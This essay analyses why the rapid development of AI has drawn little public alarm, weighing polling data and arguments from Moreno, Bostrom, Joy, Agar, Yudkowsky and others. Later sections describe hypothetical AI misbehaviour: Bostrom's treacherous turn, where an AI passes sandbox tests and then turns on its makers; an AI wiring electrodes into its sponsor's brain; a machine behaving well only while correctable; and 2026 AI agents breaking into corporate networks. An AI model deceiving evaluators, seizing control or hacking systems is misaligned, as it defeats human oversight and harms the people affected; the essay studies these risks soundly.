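# Why the unrestricted development of intelligent machines has caused so little public alarm

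## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Computer systems now do a good deal of work that requires intelligence when people do it. For decades, writers on the subject have remarked that hardly anyone has asked for limits on developing such systems. They have usually given three reasons: each improvement is useful, the change is gradual, and experts disagree about whether a self-conscious machine is possible.

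Jonathan Moreno, a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, made a checkable version of the complaint in *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?* (2019), an essay for the law school's publication The Regulatory Review. He compared two ways people might create a new kind of mind. A biologist who puts human-sourced neurons into the embryo of a non-human primate might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, and by Moreno's account a great deal of regulation covers such experiments. An engineer whose work might lead to a machine with general intelligence faced no such regulation.

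The gap is odder than it first looks because Moreno thought the engineer was far more likely to succeed. An animal's skull is the wrong shape to hold a human brain. Mice given human neural cells do not necessarily become smarter. Changes to certain genes help mice run mazes, but the improvement stays within a mouse's range. Meanwhile, thousands of engineers were improving AI almost daily.

Moreno modeled his remedy on clinical trials, which regulators review before anyone takes the new drug. He tentatively suggested that industry standards might similarly require a company to assess the implications before it took a "critical step". An agency like the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission might verify that companies kept to the standards. The review has to come early because a recall, the usual remedy for a dangerous product, may be useless against a machine that has already overtaken its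 makers. Moreno left most of the design open, including what counts as a critical step and whether anyone could refuse a company permission to take one. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reprinted the essay, and a reader who liked the idea commented there that people would have to agree on ethical standards, enforce them, and find a way to deal with products from makers outside any US agency's reach.

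Moreno's "none" was written in 2019 and needs amending now that the European Union has adopted an AI Act. It also described rules, which are a separate matter from public worry. Bill Gates was talking about worry in 2015 when he said that he did not "understand why some people aren't concerned" about a superintelligence that could exceed human control. Yet the Fortune article that quotes him, *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015), also suggests that fear of robots, computers and automation might be at its highest since the B movies of the 1950s. Gates could be right about some people and Fortune about many others, even while the gap in the law that Moreno described remained.

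### Four meanings of "little serious concern"

The phrase can mean at least four things:

- low stated concern: people do not report worry when a pollster asks them about AI
- low salience: people may report worry, but AI ranks low when they name or order their priorities among many issues
- little support for rules: people do not want the government to limit AI, or they approve of limits in principle without any regulatory urgency, that is, without pressing for binding rules soon
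- few rules made: governments have not acted, whatever the public thinks.

In autumn 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and a large majority supported compulsory independent safety benchmarks (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). But AI ranked only 11th of 16 voting issues (Pew Research Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026), and Congress had not agreed on a law (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

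A hypothetical respondent shows how one person can give all of these answers. Carol drives a school bus in Ohio, and her rent and grocery bill both went up this year. When a pollster asks whether AI is developing too fast, she says yes, because her son cannot find the kind of office job that she thinks a chatbot now does. She also says companies should have to pass independent safety tests before they release a new model. Asked how important AI is to her vote, she says it is somewhat important. On election day she chooses the candidate who talked about grocery prices, and she does not know what either candidate thinks about AI.

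Carol has not contradicted herself, but a journalist who sees only her first answer will write that voters are alarmed, and one who sees only her third will write that they do not much care. The member of Congress who won her vote will conclude that voters care about groceries.

How high AI ranks also depends on how the pollster asks the question. Pew Research Center asked about each issue separately, so a voter could call ten of them very important, and 44% said AI was. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) asked for the single most important issue. About four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for everything else. AI would look negligible in such a poll even if most voters cared about it. However, a high figure for an issue doesn't mean it is voters' top concern. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*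 (2026) reports that data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, were a major factor for over half of voters but not their most crucial issue.

Political scientists also have doubts about the single-answer question that go beyond its format. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers about the "most important problem" with answers about the "most important issue" and found them very similar. Both seemed mostly to reflect how badly people thought things were going rather than how much they cared. If so, a voter might care a great deal about AI but not name it because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Salience is also relative, because people have limited time and mental bandwidth, as Good Authority's *What is issue importance* points out. AI can therefore fall in the ranking in a year of high prices even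 if nobody has become less worried about it.

A country's laws also don't show how worried its public is about AI. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI, states in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening". If that is right, a country could have many worried people and very few rules.

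### Which machines

Here, machine intelligence means the ability of computer systems to do tasks that require intelligence in people. The term covers both a 1950s chess program and a current chatbot, and does not imply that either has an inner life. Moreno used "general intelligence" to mean a machine with the cognitive capabilities of human beings, such as attention and working memory. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

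Moreno thought machines would move quickly from human-level to superhuman intelligence. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could write software that no human could write and design better hardware to run it on, and so would overtake its makers "instantly". He called the moment when a machine achieves superhuman intelligence the "singularity", a word he credited to the mathematician Vernor Vinge in 1993. His argument relies heavily on the word "instantly", and a reader can accept both definitions while expecting the transition to take years.

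A self-conscious machine has subjective experience and is aware of itself. This is separate from capability, since a superintelligence might experience nothing and a machine that felt pain might be no smarter than a dog. One of the harmful scenarios in Slate's *The threats that artificial intelligence researchers actually worry about* (2016) is an AI that gains unilateral control of all resources, and an AI could do this without feeling anything. So an expert who doubts that machines can be conscious is not saying that capable machines are safe. Newspaper readers may not notice this difference, and the third of the standard reasons for calm depends partly on their not noticing.

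### Three explanations and their rivals

The usefulness explanation is that alarm is weak because each improvement brings benefits people want. The gradualness explanation is that no single step is large enough to provoke alarm. The disagreement explanation is that experts dispute whether self-conscious machines are possible.

All three have some support in what experts have written. Slate reported that some researchers thought the benefits of a generally intelligent machine would far outweigh the risks. Moreno expected people to keep arguing about whether such a machine had emerged even after it had, which is roughly what would happen if it arrived very gradually. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, but called true AI "utterly implausible".

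At least five other explanations compete with these:

- The danger seems remote. Even the confident experts whom Moreno cites spoke of decades.
- Other worries crowd it out, as Carol's groceries did.
- People feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
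- Firms resist rules. *Lost in Translation* describes companies that have pushed back against AI regulation in many countries.
- States fear falling behind. CNA reports that President Trump, when reporters ask why his government has set no limits, often answers that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.

These explanations account for different things. Remoteness could keep stated concern low. Crowding-out lowers salience but not stated concern. A person who feels powerless may be very worried but not write to anyone about it. Resistance by firms and rivalry between states can explain a shortage of rules even in a country where everybody is frightened.

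The usefulness, gradualness and disagreement explanations all assume that the public is not alarmed. If most people report worry, these explanations fail as accounts of stated concern. They might still explain why worry so rarely becomes a priority or a demand, but a defender has to make that narrower claim explicit and show that they explain this better than crowding-out, which is simpler and requires no special facts about machines.

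### What each explanation predicts

If usefulness calms people, those who benefit most from AI should worry less than those who benefit little. This loosely fits European data, where *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that perceived usefulness strongly shapes whether people see AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. But usefulness is a judgement, and people who already like AI may judge it useful for that reason. Comparisons between age groups are not much more reliable. In a January poll reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), voters under 30 were among those more likely to say that AI had helped them and were less likely than voters over 65 to say that it was moving too fast, as the usefulness explanation predicts. By September, the Los Angeles Times reports, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60. The questions differed, so the second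 result does not refute the first, but it does mean that a test should compare people by what they have gained from AI rather than by age.

Another version of the usefulness explanation concerns what people do. Someone may worry about AI, use it every day, and oppose any rule that would take it away. If this version is right, the people who benefit most from AI may be no calmer than others, but they should be less willing to accept limits that require them to give something up.

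If people are calm because AI improves gradually, worry should stay level while systems improve in small steps and rise after a visible jump. The jump has to be a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the public and political agenda. A record on a technical benchmark that only engineers read about would not count. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a parallel with nuclear energy, where people's preferences about regulation have proved highly sensitive to salient events. But nuclear accidents frighten people because of the harm. If worry rose after an AI system hacked a company, that would fit the gradualness explanation, but it would fit equally well with people simply reacting to the harm. A jump in ability that hurt nobody would be a better test because it would separate the two explanations.

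A steady rise in worry, without a sudden jump, would count against the explanation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that concern about risks appears to have grown over several years in the few surveys that repeated their questions. However, a survey with only two or three waves cannot show whether that growth was gradual or sudden.

If disagreement among experts keeps people calm, worry should rise when experts agree that self-conscious machines are possible, and fall when they agree that such machines are impossible. People who believe that experts agree such machines are possible should also worry more than people who believe that experts are split. History provides no clean test because experts still disagree about machine consciousness, so the evidence must come mostly from experiments in which researchers tell people different things about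 what experts think.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that nobody has a crystal ball and that researchers disagree about the scenarios, in testimony on openparliament.ca. He concluded that governments should invest in understanding the scenarios better and guard against the catastrophic ones. A public that reasoned this way would find disagreement among researchers alarming. The claim that this disagreement limits public alarm is therefore about how people do react, and it can be true even if they are mistaken to react that way.

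### What different kinds of evidence can show

Analyzing the arguments can show whether a reason for calm is a good one, but not whether anyone was calm because of it. Old essays, newspapers and records of hearings are better evidence of that, because they often include people's own explanations of why they were or were not worried. However, these sources leave out people who generally did not write about their views, such as bus drivers in 1965.

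Comparing AI with other technologies tests whether a proposed cause is enough by itself. Nuclear power was useful and experts disagreed about it. If it alarmed the public anyway, these two factors are not always enough to keep people calm, and something else about AI must help explain why it has caused so little alarm. This test is limited because nuclear power and AI also differ in many other ways.

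Polls can measure worry and support for rules, and a series of polls can show when opinion changed. They measure salience badly and are poor evidence of what causes people's attitudes. Testing causes requires an experiment in which a researcher randomly assigns some people to read about the benefits of AI or about agreement among experts, then compares their answers with those of people who read neither. A clear difference is very likely due to the text. But participants usually answer minutes later, when the researcher has just asked them to think only about AI. The experiment therefore removes competition from concerns such as rent and groceries, and that competition may matter most outside the experiment.

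Political events include that competition. They show which demands win when money and votes are at stake, and they are the only evidence on why rules pass or fail. But many happen at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. CNA reports that in the months before the November 2026 elections, Americans heard about AI agents that hacked into corporate networks, researchers' warnings of a threat to humanity, and data centers that pushed up their utility bills. An increase in worry during those months could have come from any of the three.

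## The argument that every small improvement pays

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) was fairly confident that people would choose to build a superintelligence once they knew how, because every step towards it brings "enormous economic payoffs". He expected companies to keep investing in better hardware and software as long as they faced competition and could make a profit. Their customers want better medicines, more entertainment, and machines to do boring and dangerous jobs. Armed forces have their own reasons to want AI. Bostrom also saw no "natural stopping point" at which opponents could plausibly say that machines should get no cleverer.

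This is a prediction about what people will build. The usefulness explanation draws on the same facts to explain how people feel, which takes a longer argument:

1. Each improvement in machine intelligence brings benefits that people want.
2. The benefits come soon, and they go to the people who make or use the improvement.
3. Any serious harm would come later and fall on everyone.
4. No improvement is obviously the one at which to stop.
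5. People decide about each improvement separately.
6. People who accept every improvement do not worry about where the improvements lead.

The first five premises make it likely that people will keep accepting improvements. The conclusion that the public will stay calm also requires the sixth, which Bostrom did not assert. He expected the forces behind AI to "easily overpower" any resistance until machines reached roughly human level. After that, he thought strong political opposition was conceivable, since people might see a threat to human survival. He doubted the opponents would win, because so many people would want the research to continue that a ban might be impossible to agree on or enforce.

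### Who gains and who bears the risk

Suppose a company worth $5 billion can earn $50 million by releasing a new model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, say by shutting down a power grid for weeks. The expected damage is $100 million, so the country loses on average unless users gain at least another $50 million from the release. The company still gains on average, because it cannot lose more than the $5 billion it is worth, and a 0.1% chance of losing that costs it an average of $5 million.

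Spread over 340 million Americans, the expected damage is about 30 cents per person. That is too little to make someone who saves an hour a week with the model give it up, or to make someone who never uses it write to Congress. If the damage takes ten years to appear, the manager who approved the release may have retired by then.

Small risks also add up. Suppose companies make 200 releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. The chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. After 693 releases, the chance passes 50%.

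Nobody in this story decides to take an 18% risk. The company making the 200th release faces the same 0.1% risk as the company that made the first, because the earlier releases have already either done harm or not. Anyone who wants to object to the 18% risk has to do it near the beginning, when people know least about the machines and companies have not yet planned most of the releases.

The benefits of the releases add up along with the risks, so the total risk does not prove that the releases are a mistake. If the benefits of one release justify a 0.1% chance of the harm, counting everybody's losses, then the benefits of 200 such releases may well justify an 18% chance. This no longer holds if the harm would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits, or if later releases bring smaller benefits than earlier ones.

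The total also depends on assumptions that nobody can check in advance. If all 200 models share a flaw, so that either all of them cause harm or none does, the total risk is only 0.1%. If the risk starts at 0.1% but halves after every 20 releases because engineers learn from experience, the total is about 4%. If the risk instead doubles after every 50 releases because the machines become more powerful, the total is about 53%.

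### Why competitors would ignore a ban

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that development would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids an advance merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought that any safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the more dangerous machines.

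The argument is persuasive for ordinary improvements. A country that bans better logistics software loses trade, and it is no safer if its neighbor builds the software anyway. The argument is weaker for a machine that two rival governments both expect to kill everyone, including its makers. Building it first would gain neither of them anything, and each would have a good reason to stop if it could check that the other had stopped too. Governments that were only uneasy would probably keep racing. So would governments that could not tell which improvement would be fatal, and the lack of a stopping point that Bostrom describes is most harmful in this case.

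Vinge's argument is a poor explanation of why people are calm, since he deliberately imagines governments that are terrified and development that continues regardless.

### The AI effect

People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably, a tendency researchers call the AI effect. Chess was a famous test of machine intelligence until a computer beat the world champion, and then many people decided that the computer had only been calculating. Bostrom quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1997 that machines were suddenly reading text and recognizing speech, as evidence that AI was advancing again after decades of stagnation. People who now use these abilities to deposit a check by photographing it or to dictate a message will probably say that they are using their phones, rather than AI.

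People enjoy the benefit of a technique without counting it as a step towards machine intelligence. Once a technique works, they stop calling it "AI", so the field never seems to deliver what it promises. This gives the sixth premise some support, because people who do not see a series of steps are unlikely to worry about where it leads. However, they stay calm because of the change of name, and the benefit matters only because it gets the technique into everyday use.

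Vinge described something similar in 1993, but in projects nobody had ever called AI. He thought computer networks and better interfaces between people and computers might produce superhuman intelligence, and that most of the developers did not recognize what they were working on.

The AI effect explains the lack of public alarm in 1995 better than it does in 2026. Companies now sell chatbots as AI and use the label for products they would have called software fifteen years ago. If users know they are talking to an AI, their calm can hardly come from thinking it is something else.

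### Bill Joy's proposal to give up some research

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted that the benefits were real but still wanted some of the work to stop. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired magazine, Joy (2000) wrote that "small, individually sensible advances" in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology add up to great power and great danger. He was especially worried that the products could copy themselves, so that one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, while building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

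He proposed "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the US government's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He thought verifying relinquishment would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

Joy took part of his case from a passage by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but the passage troubled him and he saw some merit in its reasoning.

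It adds to Bostrom's account, because the benefits that people have already accepted make going back harder. A hospital that has replaced its scheduling staff with software can complain about the software but cannot quickly switch it off.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy in the first place, replied that giving up whole fields would forfeit too much. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were canceled because someone might misuse the technology. He also argued that:

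- Refusing to advance would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.
- Nobody could simply close down nanotechnology, because it results from many separate projects that make things smaller.
- Bans would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. As an example, he cited a guideline in which the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, asked researchers not to build devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment.

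The cancer question is a strong objection to banning biotechnology but a weak one to that guideline, which would deprive patients of very little. The argument that a ban would forfeit the benefits is therefore weaker the more narrowly the ban can be drawn. AI is a hard case because the same general ability might help a machine find a drug and design a poison. A rule that prevented only the poison design would be worth having, but Kurzweil's example does not show how to write one.

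Other critics thought the whole proposal was impractical. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that people cannot tell in advance which technologies to give up. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance. This is a fair objection to Joy, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that the next improvement will be worth having.

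Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, disputed the assumption, often made by Joy's opponents, that the path of technology is unavoidable. They argued that it looks that way to people who predict the future of technology because they have tunnel vision. In another version of their reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recall that futurists in the 1950s expected every house to have its own miniature nuclear power plant, which never happened. An improvement can look certain to pay and still never happen, so Bostrom's claim about "every step" is too strong. His argument still holds if most steps pay, or if investors believe that they will.

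### Wanting a product and fearing where it leads

The sixth premise fails for several people in this dispute. Joy had helped design three microprocessor architectures and was frightened of what faster computers would make possible. Kurzweil wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies and had helped bring them to Joy's attention, but he wanted development to continue.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warned that a badly designed superintelligence might turn the earth into paperclip factories. He nevertheless concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought somebody would probably build it eventually anyway, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. If nanotechnology came first, he reasoned, people would have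 to survive the dangers of both technologies.

All three men were worried, but only Joy asked for broad limits. Because they were specialists, their views do not show how common this combination is among the public. But people who are not specialists can also have mixed feelings about a product. Someone can use a chatbot to write job applications and also fear that it will eliminate those jobs.

The benefits seem to have reassured one person in Joy's essay, Danny Hillis, who cofounded a supercomputer company. Hillis was at peace with the idea of people merging with robots, and had said that "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". But when Joy raised his fears at dinner, Hillis gave a different reason for calm, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy suspected that people were so accustomed to scientific breakthroughs that they accepted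 new ones without question. That habit would equally explain why people accepted breakthroughs that nobody much needed.

The sixth premise might still be true of many people. Benefits could lead them to judge a danger smaller than they otherwise would, a psychological claim that researchers have tested in experiments. People may also avoid thinking about the dangers of something they rely on. But neither effect follows from AI being profitable, and some profitable technologies, including nuclear power, met fierce opposition anyway. The economic argument explains why development is hard to stop much better than it explains why so few people are alarmed.

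### Nicholas Agar's reasons not to worry

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) that calm is justified. He was answering a later book in which Bostrom had called for delaying human-level AI until someone solved the control problem, that is, how to control what a superintelligence would do. Agar agreed that nobody had solved it, but he thought people should expect progress in AI to produce a solution, so delaying AI would only delay the solution.

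Agar distinguished unsolved problems whose solutions we can roughly foresee from those whose solutions we can't, and he put the control problem in the first group. As an example of the first group, he supposed that nobody in January 2016 could make a battery that would take an electric car more than 600 kilometers on one charge. Engineers would still have a good idea of where the solution would come from, and city planners could sensibly prepare for it. His example of the second was bringing back a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past. Nobody has more than the vaguest idea of how to do that, so it would be silly to start building cages.

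Agar's main reason was that machines would only gradually become competent at acting in the world. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar called such machines clumsy agents. If a clumsy cancer-research computer formed the goal of giving people cancer, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and somebody would notice. Programmers could then correct it much as parents correct a child, with the advantage of being able to rewrite its code. He also expected many AIs to develop side by side and restrain any that turned hostile.

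Applied to the 200 releases, Agar's claim is that engineers will learn quickly enough to lower the risk of each one. The battery comparison offers only limited support for this. Drivers can see how far a car goes and will pay for more range, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to improve it. Buyers cannot easily see whether an AI is under control, and if Vinge was right, a well-controlled machine may even sell worse. Early correction also depends on machines showing their faults while they are still weak. A machine that behaved well only while people could correct it would pass all the early tests.

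The AI agents that hacked into corporate networks in 2026 partly fit Agar's account, because people found out and could try to correct them, but by then the agents were already competent enough to break in.

Agar admitted that some risk of extinction would remain, and compared it with going for a run. A morning jog slightly raises the chance of dying of a heart attack that day, but for most healthy people the benefits are worth it. He wrote that machine learning might similarly help with cancer, climate change and poverty. Unlike a jogger, however, an AI company also puts other people at risk without their agreement. And a jogger who thought she had an 18% chance of dying on a run would not go, even if the exercise was very good for her. Agar's recommendation to go ahead depends on his earlier conclusion that the danger is very small.

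## The argument that gradual change gives no signal to stop

Danny Hillis meant to reassure Joy when he told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Other writers think that getting used to them is the danger, because people may not see where development is heading. This differs from the economic argument, in which people know where it is heading and continue because it is profitable.

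Suppose an observer follows a measure of what machines can do and is alarmed only when it rises by more than 10% in one month. If the measure grows by 5% every month, she is never alarmed, even though it rises by about 80% in a year (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80) and reaches almost 19 times its starting level after five years.

A longer comparison would help her. Someone who reacts only when the measure has doubled since he began watching will react in the fifteenth month, even though his threshold is much higher than hers. The timing of releases matters too. If a company saves up three months of improvements and releases them together, the measure jumps by almost 16% and alarms the first observer, although the machines are improving no faster.

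Real measures also fluctuate. If monthly growth averages 5% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, it has about a 44% chance of exceeding 10% in at least one month of a year. Growth will probably return to near 5% the next month, and the observer may decide that she overreacted. Steady growth can therefore escape notice for years, but only if people compare each change with the recent past and the improvements reach them in small steps.

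### Where narrow AI ends

In *Wisdom at the Brink*, the historian Michael Bess (2018) predicts that without effective regulation, a messy series of small improvements will blur the important line between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI does one kind of task well, while AGI can do most of the tasks that people can.

This is a problem for his own proposal that people should not build superintelligent machines until somebody can show they are reliably stable and obedient. Such a rule has to specify which machines it covers. If a program that books travel learns to negotiate, then to write software, and eventually to run a business, a regulator has to decide which version the rule first applies to. The maker can always object that this version is hardly different from the last one. Moreno's review before each "critical step" has the same difficulty.

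A rule can set a threshold even when change is gradual. People become adults gradually, but countries still set a voting age, and this works tolerably well because age is easy to measure. It is much harder to measure how general a machine's intelligence is, and a company that wants to avoid the rule can design its product to fall just short of whatever test the regulator chooses.

Bess expects the change to speed up. Like Moreno, he thinks an AGI might rapidly make itself far more capable, which researchers call a hard takeoff. If so, people who had no warning during the slow change would have no time to respond to the fast one. He also describes a soft takeoff, in which the machines remain stable and do not redesign themselves without limit. He sees one possible advantage in messy progress, because if many countries and companies each control part of the technology, none of them can easily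 dominate the others.

### A long run of successes

People may also learn the wrong lesson from experience. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a period in which AI systems drive trucks and operate military drones. They mostly work well, but occasionally a truck crashes or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgment. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for smarter systems. The industry builds the smarter systems, accidents become less frequent, and people conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer.

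Researchers then start to develop a general AI, which they test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. The tests go well. Anyone who still objects has to explain why earlier predictions of disaster failed and why the trend in the accident data should reverse. They also have to oppose large industries and prestigious scientists who have spent their careers on the work. The researchers release the AI, and it turns against them. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

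The AI need not have planned this from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by making money for the sponsor and being pleasant company. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. The goal never changes, but the sponsor has no reason to worry about it until the AI finds the second method.

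The ten million safe journeys in this scenario are strong evidence that a similar truck will make its next journey safely, but they are only weak evidence that a machine able to do things no truck could do will be safe.

Bostrom's story has many visible signals. The public sees the crashes and argues about them, but calm returns because each accident looks like a reason to build better AI. This reasoning requires accidents to become rarer or milder as the systems improve. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fit this pattern poorly, since they required more capable systems. If more capable systems keep causing worse incidents, people will have reason to see those incidents as an argument against building better AI.

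### Smoke without a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no event before AGI arrives will make it socially acceptable for everyone to act as if it is near. He based the argument on a psychology experiment.

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) studied how people react to a possible emergency when others are present. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes the set-up. Participants filled out a questionnaire in a small room, alone or in a group of three. After a few minutes, the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

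Yudkowsky gives the results:

- Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time.
- In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.
- Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ = 0.984). In fact, someone responded in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

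Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not want to look panicky. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, and mistakes their act for real calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. According to Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts, Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people who see others relaxing do not interpret the smoke as dangerous at all.

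These explanations predict different poll results about AI. People who are hiding their fear can admit it to a pollster, so stated concern could be high even if nobody acts. People who have decided there is no danger will say they are not worried. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, so they look more like the first group. They can also learn from published polls that many others are uneasy, which the students in the smoky room had no easy way to find out.

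Yudkowsky thinks the main purpose of a fire alarm is to remove the embarrassment of leaving. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects AI to produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will always be able to dispute what an advance means. The computer's victory at chess, for example, was partly a sign of progress in AI and partly a sign that chess requires little general intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, impressed him more because it used more general methods, but he still could not tell whether it meant AGI was ten years away.

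Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would notice in time. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they do not show how often such errors happen. He uses them only to argue that a technology feels equally distant to someone who cannot yet see how to build it, whether it is two years away or fifty.

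At one conference, after a panel of leading AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat that they were confident no machine would perform within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, which included a robot putting away dishes without breaking any. He also cites a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 352 researchers gave very different forecasts depending on how the question was worded. Researchers gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation within 121 years, but those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave even odds within 44 years.

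The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader commented under the essay that the researchers asked about occupations had first been asked about a series of increasingly difficult jobs. They may have given a later final date just to keep their answers consistent. But if the order of the questions can add decades to a forecast, the public can hardly rely on such forecasts for a warning.

Yudkowsky listed three things he thought would convince skeptical researchers that AGI was near: they could see how to build it with their current tools, their own work no longer felt difficult, or an AI impressed them in conversation. He thought an AI that could impress them this way would already be an AGI. Chatbots now impress many people, and people still disagree about whether chatbots are AGIs. This supports his claim that the signs will remain arguable, but it also suggests he was wrong to treat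 impressive conversation as proof of AGI.

He advised people to act without an alarm. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that those who wait for one will, at best, act too late to help much.

### Acting without an alarm

Grace agreed that people are afraid to look fearful, but thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated what fire alarms do. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for instructions, then readily obeyed someone in a vest who told them to leave. A few films are thin evidence about how people usually behave, but they show that common knowledge of an alarm is sometimes not enough to make people leave, and that an order from someone who seems to be in charge may work better.

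Her more important argument is that people often act on a danger before any single event makes it undeniable. She thinks concern about the ozone layer began with a few investigators. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that the layer was at risk, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. Concern about climate change and genetic engineering also grew without an obvious alarm. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, an unmistakable alarm, did not make Japan surrender before the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

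Grace describes a more ordinary process, in which someone asks whether anybody else can smell something, a second person says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each makes it slightly less embarrassing for the next to show concern. Impersonal evidence also helps, because pointing to what a new program can do is easier than admitting that AI frightens you.

Her examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they usually act in time, since a list of famous worries leaves out the dangers that nobody noticed. A slow build-up of concern may be enough for a problem that develops over decades but useless against a hard takeoff. Grace herself says the process does not look "obviously up to the challenge", though she does not consider it hopeless.

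She also points out that someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency does not look frightened. If a university requires students to leave whenever an alarm rings, no student has to be the first to panic. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that people respond to alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood. Governments could also decide in advance which test results would require an AI company to stop for a review, even if the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, as they are for smoke detectors.

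### When slow change is itself the danger

Bess, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a slow approach makes a disaster harder to see coming. In a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a slow change could itself be the disaster, which they call "gradual disempowerment". Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. As AI replaces human work and judgment, this dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors that do not.

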